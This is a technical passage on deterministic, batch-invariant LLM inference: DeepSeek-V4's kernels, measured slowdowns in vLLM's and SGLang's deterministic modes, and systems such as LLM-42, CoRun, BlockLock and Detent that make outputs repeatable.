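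DeepSeek's attention kernels avoid ordinary split-KV. One kernel processes each sequence on a single core, which works well as long as every core has a sequence, but leaves cores idle when too few sequences remain for the last round. For example, if 148 sequences each take the same time on a GPU with 132 cores, they need two rounds, and 116 cores are idle during the second. That round can be long because DeepSeek-V4 accepts contexts of up to a million tokens.

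A second kernel handles the last round, using several cores for each sequence. If eight cores shared each of the 16 sequences, 128 cores would be busy. Ideally, the last round would then take an eighth of a unit, and the total time would fall from 2 units to 1.125. The cores exchange their partial results through distributed shared memory, which lets a group of neighbouring cores read each other's fast memory directly.

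The batch determines which of two kernels processes a sequence, so both kernels have to give the same bits. *DeepSeek-V4* states that the second kernel adds in the same order as the first, but doesn't specify the order. For example, the first kernel could divide the keys into eight segments, sum each segment separately, and combine the eight results from first to last. The second kernel could then give each segment to a different core and combine the results in the same order.

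Thinking Machines Lab's design fixes the split size, so the kernel can divide the work the same way for every batch. DeepSeek keeps only the order of additions constant and allows the number of cores to change. This leaves more room for speed but requires two kernels that produce bitwise identical results.

### Replacing cuBLAS in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library, DeepGEMM, throughout the model because, it says, cuBLAS can't provide batch invariance. This conflicts with the comment in vLLM's source code that split-K is the only obstacle on Hopper GPUs. Both statements may be reasonable for their purposes, since vLLM restricts cuBLAS to certain kernels and DeepSeek may have meant cuBLAS as it normally runs.

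DeepGEMM avoids split-K in most cases. This could make it slower for very small batches, so DeepSeek added optimizations to compensate. One multiplication in the model's hyper-connections still needs split-K. Hyper-connections carry several parallel versions of each token's representation from layer to layer and mix them. The multiplication's output has only 24 columns, so a small batch provides very little work to divide among the cores. The kernel stores each part of the sum separately, and a later kernel adds the parts in a fixed order.

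That makes the multiplication deterministic from run to run, but batch invariance also requires that the division into parts not change with the batch. LMSYS (2026) reports that SGLang's implementation of the successor model, DeepSeek-V4.1, computes the sums for the mixing step in a fixed order "independent of batch size", so a token gets the same mixing coefficients in any batch.

The compiler can also change the bits of a kernel's output. DeepSeek wrote many of its kernels in TileLang, a programming language for GPU kernels, and turned off the compiler's faster but less exact arithmetic by default. Its engineers also matched TileLang's rules for simplifying formulas to those of NVIDIA's compiler. Programmers can then replace a hand-written kernel with a TileLang version that gives identical bits, so they can still reproduce old results.

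### Gradients in DeepSeek-V4

Training also requires gradients to be deterministic from run to run. Attention in DeepSeek-V4 is partly sparse, so each query uses only the stored entries that seem most relevant. Several queries may use the same entry, and each contributes to its gradient. This resembles the scatter-add problem described earlier. To keep the additions in the same order on every run, DeepSeek replaced atomic additions with the separate per-core buffers described in the previous section.

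The mixture-of-experts layers have a similar problem. Different GPUs send data to the same buffer on a receiving GPU, and their cores used to settle the write positions as they sent the data, so the positions and the order of later additions depended on timing. DeepSeek solved this by determining the order of tokens on each GPU in advance and giving each sending GPU a separate area of the buffer.

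### Using a seed to repeat interrupted work

*DeepSeek-V4* also describes a practical use for exact repetition. DeepSeek's cluster can interrupt a job at any time to make room for a more urgent one. Long answers are more likely to be interrupted because they take longer to generate. If the system restarted unfinished answers with new random choices, the model would therefore learn from a sample with too many short answers.

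With batch-invariant kernels and the same seed, a restarted answer would match the original exactly, which would remove this bias. But restarting repeats all the decoding, so DeepSeek instead saves each token as soon as the model produces it. After a hardware failure, the system runs the saved tokens through prefill to rebuild the key-value cache and then continues from the last token.

### The overhead DeepSeek reports

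DeepSeek gives no timings for any of these kernels, so their overhead can't be compared with the figures for other kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* calls the libraries' overhead "minimal" and that of batch-invariant decoding "negligible". For matrix multiplication, it states that DeepGEMM matches or beats standard split-K in most major scenarios, but does not identify the exceptions.

The claim is plausible because DeepSeek addressed the two main sources of lost speed, idle cores in attention and poorly optimized matrix multiplication. DeepSeek also used the kernels throughout a model of this size, which suggests that any slowdown was acceptable. But the loss depends heavily on the matrix shapes and the baseline, and for Thinking Machines Lab's matrix kernel it ranged from 20% in one test to 63% in another. DeepSeek also had the advantage of designing its model and kernels together, which an engine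 serving many different models doesn't have.

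## How much speed do the batch-invariant modes of serving engines lose?

With a small model on one GPU and many requests, the batch-invariant modes of vLLM and SGLang have usually taken about 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as normal mode, a throughput loss of 14–38%. Small batches and large models have produced bigger slowdowns, up to 4.6 times for a single decode step. Response times on busy servers have risen as much as tenfold, partly because requests had to queue.

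### The developers' own timings

In the first published measurement, described earlier, Thinking Machines Lab found that batch-invariant kernels raised the running time from 26 seconds to 55, which later fell to 42. The lab attributes much of the remaining slowdown to vLLM's FlexAttention support, which nobody had optimized much at the time.

Later the same month, LMSYS timed SGLang's deterministic mode on 256 requests to Qwen3-8B, using one H200. Each prompt and each answer had 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. With the attention library FlashInfer, the shortest test took 30.85 seconds normally and 43.99 seconds in deterministic mode, so r was 1.43. Across the three lengths, with FlashInfer and FlashAttention-3, deterministic mode added 24.4% to 46.0% to the running time, with an average of 34.35%.

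LMSYS presents its 34.35% average slowdown as an improvement on Thinking Machines Lab's 61.5%. Both figures are added time (42 seconds is 61.5% more than 26), so the throughput losses are about 26% and 38%. The two tests also used different engines and request lengths, so the gap doesn't measure how much SGLang's developers improved the kernels. LMSYS's average excludes the Triton attention kernels, which added 45–55% to the time. Including them raises the average over all nine timings to 39% more time, or a 28% loss of throughput.

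Each of these percentages compares an attention library with itself, so the loss can look smaller for a library that is slow in normal mode. FlashInfer's smallest increase, 24.4%, came from the longest test, where its normal mode took 1,624 seconds and FlashAttention-3's took 1,438. FlashInfer's deterministic mode took 40% longer than FlashAttention-3's normal mode. An operator who always picks the fastest library would have an r of 1.43, 1.46 and 1.36 at the three lengths.

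### All the measurements together

Four research groups have since timed these modes. Each used them as a baseline for a faster alternative it had built, so it had some reason to choose tests in which the baseline did badly. Gond and colleagues tested SGLang, Zhao and colleagues tested vLLM, and Xin and colleagues tested both. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) timed vLLM on fixed batches of four requests, each with a 64-token answer.

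The first part of the table covers tests with a fixed amount of work, where a longer running time means a proportional loss of throughput. The second part covers response times, which, as explained earlier, don't translate into a throughput loss. Three values separated by slashes are for the three lengths LMSYS tested.

| Source | Model | GPU | Engine | Load | r | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
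| *Fixed amount of work* | | | | | | |
| Thinking Machines Lab, first version | Qwen3-8B | one, unspecified | vLLM, Sept 2025 | 1,000 requests, about 100 tokens out | 2.1 | 53% |
| Thinking Machines Lab, better attention | Qwen3-8B | one, unspecified | vLLM, Sept 2025 | same | 1.6 | 38% |
| LMSYS, FlashInfer | Qwen3-8B | H200 | SGLang, Sept 2025 | 256 requests | 1.43 / 1.46 / 1.24 | 30 / 32 / 20% |
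| LMSYS, FlashAttention-3 | Qwen3-8B | H200 | SGLang, Sept 2025 | 256 requests | 1.27 / 1.30 / 1.36 | 21 / 23 / 26% |
| LMSYS, Triton | Qwen3-8B | H200 | SGLang, Sept 2025 | 256 requests | 1.55 / 1.45 / 1.45 | 36 / 31 / 31% |
| Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | H100 PCIe | SGLang 0.5.3rc0 | 4,096 requests, eight workloads | 1.32–1.56 | 24–36% |
| Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | H100 PCIe | SGLang 0.5.3rc0 | 11 requests decoding | 2.2 | 55% |
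| Zhao and colleagues | three large models | unspecified | vLLM 0.25.0 | 300 requests, six workloads | up to 3.8 | up to 74% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-235B-A22B | unspecified | vLLM 0.25.0 | 300 requests of varied length | 3.4 | 70% |
| Zhao and colleagues | unspecified | unspecified | vLLM 0.25.0 | one decode step, batch of 32 | 4.6 | 78% |
| Qi and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | one, unspecified | vLLM, 2026 | batches of 4 | 2.26–2.50 | 56–60% |
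| Qi and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | one, unspecified | vLLM, 2026 | batches of 4 | 2.18–2.31 | 54–57% |
| Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | H100 | SGLang, 2026 | chats | 1.20 | 17% |
| Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | H100 | SGLang, 2026 | long documents | 1.17 | 14% |
| Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | H100 | SGLang, 2026 | 512 sampled answers | 1.25 | 20% |
| Xin and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 × H100 | SGLang, 2026 | 512 sampled answers | 1.52 | 34% |
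| Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | 4 × H100 | SGLang, 2026 | 512 sampled answers | 1.55 | 35% |
| Xin and colleagues | five deployments | several | SGLang, 2026 | one decode step | 1.36–2.00 | 26–50% |
| *Response time* | | | | | | |
| Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | H100 PCIe | SGLang 0.5.3rc0 | 12 requests per second | 2.2 | – |
| Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | H100 PCIe | SGLang 0.5.3rc0 | 18 requests per second | 3.7 | – |
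| Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | H100 | SGLang, 2026 | 12–18 requests per second | 1.39–1.49 | – |
| Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | B200 | SGLang, 2026 | chats | 1.6 | – |
| Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | B200 | SGLang, 2026 | long documents | 2.6 | – |
| Xin and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Llama-3.1-70B | 4 × H100 | SGLang, 2026 | 8 or 64 requests at a time | 1.4–1.9 | – |
| Xin and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Llama-3.1-70B | 4 × H100 | SGLang, 2026 | nine loads, some at full capacity | 1.59–6.34 | – |
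| Xin and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Llama-3.1-70B | 4 × H100 | vLLM 0.26.0 | four loads, two at full capacity | 2.83–10.3 | – |

For the offline tests, the sampled answers, the B200 and the fixed numbers of requests, Xin and colleagues compare SGLang's deterministic mode only with Detent, their own batch-invariant system, and separately compare Detent with normal mode. The table's ratios for these tests combine the two comparisons, so they carry some extra rounding error.

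In the test with 11 requests, a single request for a deterministic answer slowed down the other ten. Ten requests in normal mode produced 845 tokens per second in total, and an eleventh in normal mode raised this to 931. When the eleventh needed a deterministic answer, SGLang had to run the whole batch through batch-invariant kernels. The total fell to 415, and the other ten requests lost more than half their speed.

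Xin and colleagues also timed complete reinforcement-learning steps with Llama-3.1-8B, which included generating answers and training on them. With SGLang's deterministic mode and a training program with batch-invariant operations, a step took 1.47 times as long per generated token as with ordinary software.

### Which operations lose the time

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the loss in the one published breakdown. Zhao and colleagues timed every operation in a decode step of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters, and added up the times over all layers.

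| Operation | Time added by batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplications, four groups | 8.61–19.16 ms per group |
| Attention | 13.97 ms |
| Final layer, which scores the candidate tokens | 0.87 ms |
| RMSNorm | 0.20 ms |

Even if three of the four groups were at the bottom of that range, the matrix multiplications would add 45 ms, more than three times as much as attention does. Batch-invariant versions of RMSNorm and similar small operations took 2.1 to 5.6 times as long when tested alone, but RMSNorm takes up so little of a normal step that slowing it down adds almost nothing.

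Tested alone, the batch-invariant matrix multiplication took up to 36.2 times as long as the standard one. The ratio grew with the length of the sums and shrank as the output became wider. This fits the kernel design described in the previous section, because split-K helps most when the sums are long and the outputs are few.

Gond and colleagues found a ratio of about 2.7 between peak matrix-multiplication speeds, as described earlier, but this probably overstates how much multiplications slowed in their serving tests. The largest offline slowdown they measured was r = 1.56. If every multiplication had taken 2.7 times as long, that slowdown would mean multiplications normally took only a third of the running time, and they usually take more than that in a language model of this size.

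Attention adds more to the slowdown when contexts are long or vary in length, because both engines' batch-invariant modes run FlashAttention-3 with a single split. Zhao and colleagues measured this effect by turning off only split-KV during decode in normal vLLM. Throughput fell by 15–41% when prompt lengths varied and by 1–9% when they were similar. When lengths vary, the other cores wait for the one handling the longest context. The B200 results in the table fit this, since SGLang's mode took 1.6 times as long on chats and 2.6 times as long on documents of about 8,000 tokens.

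Most of the loss seems to come from decode, at least for small batches. In Qi and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode added 1.15 to 1.20 seconds on all eight datasets, although normal running time varied from 0.80 to 0.93 seconds. This nearly constant increase suggests that most of the added time came from the 64 decode steps in every test, at about 18 ms per step.

### Why the measurements disagree

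Kernel quality explains a large part of the spread. Gond and colleagues found a 36% loss in early 2026 when running Llama-3.1-8B offline on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Xin and colleagues found a 17% loss in November with the same model and dataset, also offline. They also found that the deterministic mode in their newer version of SGLang ran 1.76 times as fast as in the version Gond and colleagues had used. Both versions followed the same rule against regrouping sums, so at least this part of the original slowdown could be avoided without giving up batch invariance.

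In Xin and colleagues' tests on the same models and GPUs, the smallest slowdown was 2.83 times in vLLM and 1.59 times in SGLang. vLLM's batch-invariant mode used matrix kernels written in Triton, while SGLang's used the faster library DeepGEMM. vLLM also limited communication between GPUs to a single channel. The largest slowdowns are harder to compare, because half of the loads tested in vLLM were at the normal mode's full capacity, compared with two of nine in SGLang.

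CUDA graphs can change the result by a similar amount. A CUDA graph records a sequence of kernels once and then starts the whole sequence with a single command, which saves the CPU from launching hundreds of short kernels at every decode step. When LMSYS ran SGLang's deterministic mode on an H100 with 16 requests, CUDA graphs raised throughput from 442 to 1,246 tokens per second with FlashInfer, and by factors of 2.79 to 2.93 across the three attention libraries. If only the normal mode uses CUDA graphs in a comparison, most of the measured slowdown therefore comes from launching kernels rather than from batch invariance.

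The effect of batch size is less consistent. In Gond and colleagues' tests, r fell from 2.2 with 11 requests to 1.32–1.56 with thousands of requests available. This fits the kernel design, which wastes more of the GPU on small batches because they leave cores idle. But Zhao and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests for Tencent's large model Hy3 and found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode gained relatively little, because its inefficient kernels were still the bottleneck.

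Model size alone doesn't seem to increase the loss. In Qi and colleagues' tests, vLLM's mode increased running time by an average of 138% for Qwen3-8B and 127% for Qwen3-14B. Splitting a model across several GPUs is a more likely cause of larger losses. When Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers with each of three models, SGLang's mode reduced throughput by 20% for an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU and by 34–35% for two models on four GPUs. One of those two, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so the amount of arithmetic can't explain its larger loss.

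There are two plausible reasons why more GPUs would increase the loss:

- The engines normally choose among several all-reduce methods according to the size of the message, but their batch-invariant modes always use one. In the versions that Xin and colleagues tested, this was a tree method from NVIDIA's communication library.
- Each GPU holds only part of each matrix, so it has fewer tiles to divide among its cores. If four GPUs shared the 32 tiles in the previous section's example equally, each would get 8 tiles for its 132 cores.

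Mixture-of-experts models may also lose speed because the batch-invariant modes use a single fixed kernel configuration instead of a table of tuned ones. Xin and colleagues' bit-for-bit comparison, described earlier, suggests that this restriction is sometimes unnecessary.

### How queues turn a twofold slowdown into a tenfold one

Suppose a server can complete 10 requests per second in normal mode and r is 1.5, so it can complete about 6.7 in batch-invariant mode. If 5 requests arrive per second, both modes keep up. If 10 arrive, the batch-invariant server's backlog grows by about 3.3 requests per second. After a minute, 200 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 30 seconds before the server starts on it.

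If requests arrive at the normal mode's maximum rate, a request that arrives T seconds into the test waits (r − 1)T seconds. A longer test would therefore show a larger slowdown for the same kernels.

Xin and colleagues set their loads as fractions of the normal mode's maximum throughput, up to 100%. A mode with r = 2 can't keep up with any load above 50%. They report that the queue kept growing in the runs with the largest gaps between the deterministic modes and Detent. The ratios of 6.34 and 10.3 are therefore poor measures of kernel speed. Xin and colleagues also ran each system at 67–100% of its own maximum throughput, so that no queue kept growing. In the two cases they give, one for each engine, the deterministic mode still took 2.0–2.3 times as long per token as Detent, which was about 10% slower than normal mode.

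Deterministic mode can make responses much slower even without a long queue. At 12 requests per second, Gond and colleagues measured a median response time of 2.15 seconds in normal mode and 4.64 seconds in deterministic mode. At 18 requests per second, deterministic mode raised the median from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds and the 99th percentile from 17.4 to 71.1 seconds. The median time to first token in deterministic mode at this higher rate was only 76 ms, so most requests started almost immediately.

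The extra time must have come after the first token. When each request takes longer but new ones arrive at the same rate, more requests run at once, so the batch grows and each decode step takes even longer. Xin and colleagues repeated this test at the same request rates with newer software and found response times only 39–49% above normal. They used the SXM version of the H100, which is faster than the PCIe version in the original test, so the same request rates also put a lighter load on the GPU.

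### Supported hardware and newer versions

vLLM's batch-invariant mode now runs on more hardware than when it first appeared. An earlier version of vLLM's documentation required an NVIDIA GPU of the Hopper generation or later, such as the H100 or B100. The current documentation from vLLM also includes older NVIDIA GPUs back to the A100's generation, three generations of AMD Instinct GPUs, and Intel GPUs that support Triton. The developers have tested the mode on models from more than a dozen families, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, but still describe it as a beta feature.

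Two changes in the current version of vLLM should make its batch-invariant mode faster. The mode can now vary its matrix tile sizes, and it keeps vLLM's own all-reduce kernels on, with a fixed order of addition. Xin and colleagues tested version 0.26.0, in which the mode still turned those kernels off, so their vLLM figures may overstate the current loss. However, when the tile sizes vary, vLLM can't use the speed-up from PyTorch's compiler. The documentation gives no timings for the net effect.

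SGLang's current documentation gives no newer timings either. It lists CUDA graphs and chunked prompts as available in deterministic mode with all three attention libraries. It also includes an example for a mixture-of-experts model, a type the mode didn't support in 2025.

Depending on the attention library, deterministic mode can lose more speed than LMSYS's timings show. FlashInfer can't reuse stored prefixes in deterministic mode, and LMSYS turned prefix reuse off in both modes for its tests. In Xin and colleagues' chat workload, about 64% of prompt tokens repeated the previous turn of the conversation. A server using FlashInfer in deterministic mode would have to process all of those tokens again.

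LMSYS said in 2025 that it hoped to reduce the gap to under 20%. Xin and colleagues' offline runs of Llama-3.1-8B on one H100 took 17–20% more time, which meets or nearly meets that goal. Their runs on four GPUs took 52–55% more time, which is still well short of it.

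## Can ordinary fast kernels be made repeatable instead?

Ordinary kernels can give repeatable results if the serving system controls the conditions under which they run. Four systems published in 2026, LLM-42, CoRun, BlockLock and Detent, do this in different ways. Under favourable conditions, each is much faster than the batch-invariant modes of vLLM and SGLang. But LLM-42 slows down when most requests must be deterministic, CoRun when few requests run at once, BlockLock when prompts vary widely in length, and Detent when traffic changes.

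### What the four systems rely on

Most fast kernels, including standard matrix multiplication and RMSNorm, are position-invariant, so a request's output bits change only if the batch changes shape or the engine selects a different kernel. Cankaya relies on this property to recompute the outputs of unmodified engines bit for bit, which requires a record of the original conditions. The four systems do not need to know which other requests were in the batch, because they either keep the conditions constant or compare the output with a reference computed under constant conditions.

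Ring all-reduce and split-KV attention, both described earlier, are not position-invariant. The usual fix is to use an all-reduce with a fixed tree and a single split in attention.

The approach also assumes that one request's values never enter another's computation. Xin and colleagues point out that some 8-bit formats break this assumption because they scale the whole batch by a factor that depends on all its values. Some mixture-of-experts models may also break it if each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens, because another request's token can take the last place.

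### LLM-42 checks tokens after generating them

LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues, generates tokens with ordinary kernels and then checks them in a separate pass that always has the same shape. The checking pass determines the final answer.

The idea comes from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts a few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. In LLM-42, the same model drafts and checks. The drafts can be wrong only because of rounding, so most are right, and LLM-42 can draft 32 to 64 tokens before each check, compared with the usual two to eight in ordinary speculative decoding.

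With a window of four tokens, the procedure works like this:

1. The engine processes the prompt separately from other prompts, so the first output token, T₀, is the same on every run.
2. It decodes three draft tokens, D₁, D₂ and D₃, in an ordinary batch with whatever other requests are running.
3. The checking pass takes T₀, D₁, D₂ and D₃ as input and computes the token that should follow each of them. This gives T₁, T₂, T₃ and T₄.
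4. The engine compares each draft with the corresponding result of the check.

If all three drafts match, the engine keeps them and T₄, an extra token from the check. If D₁ matches but D₂ doesn't, the engine keeps T₁ and T₂, discards D₂ and D₃, and resumes ordinary decoding after T₂. T₂ is valid because the check computed it from T₀ and a correct D₁, but T₃ is invalid because its input included the wrong token D₂.

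When fewer than four tokens remain at the end of an answer, the engine pads the check to keep its shape fixed. Every check yields at least one new token, so repeated mismatches can't stall the answer. The user receives tokens only after the check.

Even when every draft token matches, the keys and values that ordinary decoding stored may differ in their last bits from those of the checking pass, which could change a later token. LLM-42 therefore always overwrites them with the checking pass's keys and values. A prover that wanted to hash the model's scores would also have to take them from the checking pass.

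### Small and large windows

A small window is inefficient because the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory to check only a few tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, checking took up to 0.75 milliseconds per token with small windows and 0.05 milliseconds with a window of 512.

A larger window wastes more drafts. If the tenth draft is wrong, a window of 32 tokens discards 22 drafts and a window of 256 discards 246. In a test at 12 requests per second, the overhead of decoding tokens again rose from 6.81% with a window of 32 to 46.41% with a window of 256. More than half of the requests needed no rollback, and a minority needed many.

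LLM-42 reduces both kinds of waste by checking several requests together. Eight requests with 32-token windows fill a 256-token pass, but a mismatch in one request discards only that request's drafts.

Gond and colleagues tested this with every request deterministic. When each pass checked one request, the 99th-percentile response time was 615 seconds with a window of 16, 56 seconds with 128 and 100 seconds with 512. Passes that checked 256 tokens from 4, 8 or 16 requests reduced it to 34–35 seconds, still slower than the 28 seconds of SGLang's deterministic mode at the same request rate.

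### When LLM-42 is fast

LLM-42 does best when few requests need determinism, because the others skip the check. In the test described earlier, where one of 11 requests had to be deterministic, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second in total, more than twice as many as SGLang's deterministic mode and 2% fewer than normal mode. With 2% of requests deterministic and 12 requests arriving per second, the median response time rose from 2.15 to 2.21 seconds, or about 3%.

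The evidence on LLM-42's speed is mixed when every request must be deterministic. In offline tests, Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the eighth. Zhao and colleagues, who developed CoRun, found LLM-42 slower than their batch-invariant baseline. They point out that with 256 requests running and a window of 64, an average of four requests come due for a check at every decode step.

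The two groups also measured different amounts of wasted work. Gond and colleagues had to recompute at most 11% of tokens in their offline tests. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 rejected 18% of the draft tokens for Qwen3-8B, 24% for Qwen3-32B and 45% for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Different models and loads probably explain part of the gap, since batch sizes vary less when all requests are available at the start. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small rounding difference can also send a token to a different expert, which changes the calculation far more than the rounding difference itself.

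The LLM-42 prototype briefly pauses every request during a check, including those that don't need determinism. It also can't reuse stored keys and values across the turns of a conversation, because prompt processing groups sums differently from the checking pass.

### MarginGate checks only close decisions

Most of LLM-42's checks confirm a token that was already right. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found that, across five models and three benchmarks, changing the batch size altered the next token in only 0.3–1.3% of steps where the preceding text was still the same.

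MarginGate uses the gap between the two highest scores to decide which tokens to check. If rounding can change each score by at most ε, the top two candidates can swap places only if their scores differ by at most about 2ε. With ε = 0.1, for example, a token with top scores of 20.0 and 19.9 needs a check, but one with top scores of 20.0 and 18.0 doesn't.

Chu and colleagues have no proven value for ε, so they try several thresholds for each model and choose the smallest one that makes every test answer repeatable. With thresholds chosen on one mathematics benchmark, MarginGate checked 18.56% of steps for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.05% for Qwen2.5-14B. LLM-42's checks added 2.23 and 1.99 times as much time, respectively.

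The saving is smaller for models whose top candidates often have close scores. A version of Qwen-7B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 needed checks on 49.50% of steps. About a tenth of its changed tokens were outside the 50 highest-scoring candidates, which suggests that near-ties are not the only steps at risk.

MarginGate is less suitable than LLM-42 for strict verification. Its threshold comes from tests, so a rare change could escape the check. It also leaves the stored keys and values unchanged unless a check changes the token. Chu and colleagues found that rounding differences in them stayed small and did not grow before the first changed token, but were not zero. The text can therefore match even when a hash of the scores differs.

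### CoRun keeps the batch shape constant

CoRun doesn't need to check or discard tokens, because it fixes the shape of the computation in advance. The method has four parts:

- Each prompt runs alone at its natural length. If the prompt is too long for one step, the engine cuts it into chunks of fixed size.
- Every decode step has the same number of rows. Zhao and colleagues used 256, so a batch with 40 active requests contains 216 rows of padding.
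- Decoding uses a single attention split and an all-reduce with a fixed tree. Split-KV can stay on for prompts, because each prompt runs under the same conditions every time.
- Each request has its own random-number state, which moves with it to another row.

Zhao and colleagues prove by induction that these rules make the output repeatable. Processing the prompt by itself produces the same scores and the same stored keys and values for the request on every run. If two runs match before a decode step, the fixed shape and position-invariant kernels make them match after it. The request's own random number then selects the same token in both runs, so they also match at the start of the next step.

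CoRun requires little new code. It adds a layer around vLLM's scheduler that hides all other requests while one prompt runs. For decoding, it uses vLLM's existing ability to pad a batch to the size of a recorded CUDA graph, and records a graph for only one batch size.

On three large models, CoRun's throughput was 15–324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. One decode step with 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds in normal mode, 88.4 in batch-invariant mode and 32.6 with CoRun. CoRun took 1.68 times as long as normal mode but removed about four fifths of the time that batch-invariant mode added.

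The largest remaining loss comes from processing prompts one at a time. When 256 requests arrived together at a server running Qwen3-235B-A22B, CoRun spent the first 30 seconds processing prompts and decoded nothing. Ordinary vLLM finished processing the prompts in 20 seconds. Once CoRun started decoding, it reached 83% of ordinary vLLM's peak rate. The loss is smaller with long prompts, which gain little from sharing a batch, and with long answers, where decoding takes up more of the total time.

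In one test with DeepSeek-V3, CoRun was even faster than normal mode because it always puts prompts and decoding in separate batches. The model's attention kernel could not use a CUDA graph when they shared a batch.

### Why CoRun is slow with few requests

CoRun does almost the same work for one active request as for 256. When Zhao and colleagues ran a single request with different amounts of padding, throughput fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rows. CoRun was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode with more than 64 rows, and the main tests used 256 rows.

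This can happen even on a busy server, because most rows are empty while the last few long answers finish. CoRun's gains were smallest on such a workload. Operators can choose fewer rows, but requests then have to wait when traffic rises. Changing the number of rows during operation could also change the bits.

The loss of speed can be large. Qi and colleagues, who developed BlockLock, ran batches of only four requests through their own imitation of CoRun with 256 rows. With Qwen3-8B, a batch took 4.31 seconds, compared with 1.28 seconds for ordinary batching. Nearly all the added time came from decoding, since processing the prompts one at a time added only about 25 milliseconds.

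### BlockLock gives each request a row of fixed width

BlockLock lets prompts share a batch, but fixes the batch size and the space that each prompt occupies. Some systems instead pad every prompt to the length of the longest one. If a 150-token prompt is in a batch of four and the longest prompt has 170 tokens, the batch has 4 × 170 = 680 positions. If the longest has 300 tokens, the batch has 1,200 positions, and the different shape can change the bits computed for the 150-token prompt.

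The main version, BlockLock-Rows, rounds prompt lengths up to a multiple of 64, so the 150-token prompt gets a row of 192 positions. It shares its batch only with prompts that also fit in 192 positions. The batch always has 4 × 192 = 768 positions, whatever the other prompts contain. All four requests then decode together.

BlockLock-Pack instead places the prompts end to end in one long row, with the protected prompt last and filler just before it. In a row of 384 positions with a protected prompt of 192 tokens, the filler takes 12 positions if the other prompt has 180 tokens and 92 if it has 100. The protected prompt therefore always occupies the last 192 positions, and a mask prevents it from attending to anything before them. Because BlockLock-Pack then decodes only the protected request, it suits a spot check of one answer but not a server that has to answer every request.

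Qi and colleagues timed BlockLock-Rows in vLLM on eight datasets, with four requests per batch and 64 output tokens per request. It added an average of 6.9% to ordinary vLLM's running time for Qwen3-8B and 5.4% for Qwen3-14B. In PyTorch, it added less than 1% to the running time of ordinary padded batching. BlockLock-Rows took less than half as long as vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

The overhead was higher when rows contained more padding. In separate PyTorch tests, BlockLock-Rows took 43.5% longer than ordinary batching on one group of code-editing requests. With rows of 4,096 positions and 128 output tokens, it took 12.1% longer, a slightly larger overhead than the imitation of CoRun had.

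These timings also omit much of what happens on a real server. All four requests started together and generated the same number of tokens, so there were no queues and no empty rows. If one request finished early, a server would have to fill its row with padding or another request to keep the batch size constant. BlockLock doesn't yet support prefix caching or chunked prompts, and Qi and colleagues tested no mixture-of-experts models.

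### A fixed shape is not always enough

Qi and colleagues also found a kernel whose output varied even when the shape stayed the same. They ran Qwen3-8B on an H100 with a single prompt, no other requests and no random sampling. PyTorch selected the attention kernel from NVIDIA's cuDNN library, and three runs with ordinary padded batching produced three different texts. In one case, a score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which reversed the order of the top two tokens.

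Disabling cuDNN attention and TF32, a reduced-precision format for matrix multiplication, eliminated the variation. The cause within the cuDNN kernel was not identified. Keeping the batch shape constant would not help with such a kernel, so a system that relies on position invariance has to test each kernel on the hardware it will use.

### Detent fixes how the engine selects kernels

Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are batch-invariant once their settings are fixed. For those kernels, the batch affects the result only because the engine uses it to choose the kernel or its settings. Detent fixes the few values through which the batch influences that choice, which makes the output batch-invariant without constraining the batch.

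As a simplified example, suppose an engine counts the tokens in a batch, finds the nearest size in a table, and reads four kernel settings from that row. The batch affects these settings only through the row number, so fixing that number fixes all four. Detent calls such a fixed value a pin.

Real selection code is much larger. For FlashAttention-3 on Llama-3.1-70B, it contains 8,076 values, of which 26 determine the kernel. To find the pins with Detent, an engineer first writes the selection code in a small language based on Python and marks the inputs that depend on the batch. A solver then turns the code into a graph and finds the smallest set of values that blocks every path from those inputs to the kernel choice. This is a standard graph theory problem called minimum cut.

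The solver found three pins for attention and three for all-reduce. Qwen3-30B-A3B needed another three for its mixture-of-experts layers. One of these, the row number in a table of tuned configurations, fixed 14 of the 16 batch-dependent settings in those layers.

Detent still needs batch-invariant kernels, and ordinary kernels are not always suitable. Xin and colleagues used the DeepGEMM library for matrix multiplication, modified FlashAttention-3 to divide the keys at fixed intervals, and wrote new all-reduce kernels. Detent is therefore closer to the batch-invariant modes than the other three systems. It has the advantage of choosing among fast settings instead of using one conservative setting for every workload.

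### How Detent chooses fast settings

The fastest values for the pins depend on the traffic. Splitting attention helps with a few long documents, for example, but may not help with many short chats. Detent measures a sample workload before deployment, chooses the values, and keeps them constant while serving.

Testing every combination would take too long. Detent assumes that different types of kernel run one after another, so that the total time is

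T = C + T_attention + T_all-reduce + T_experts + T_matrix,

where C is the time for everything else and each of the other terms depends only on the settings for that type of kernel. The fastest setting for each type then gives the fastest combination. With ten options for attention and ten for all-reduce, this means comparing 20 options instead of 100 pairs. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it reduced 1,607,040 combinations to 3,020 separate options, of which Detent measured 76. Tuning one workload took about 10 to 19 minutes.

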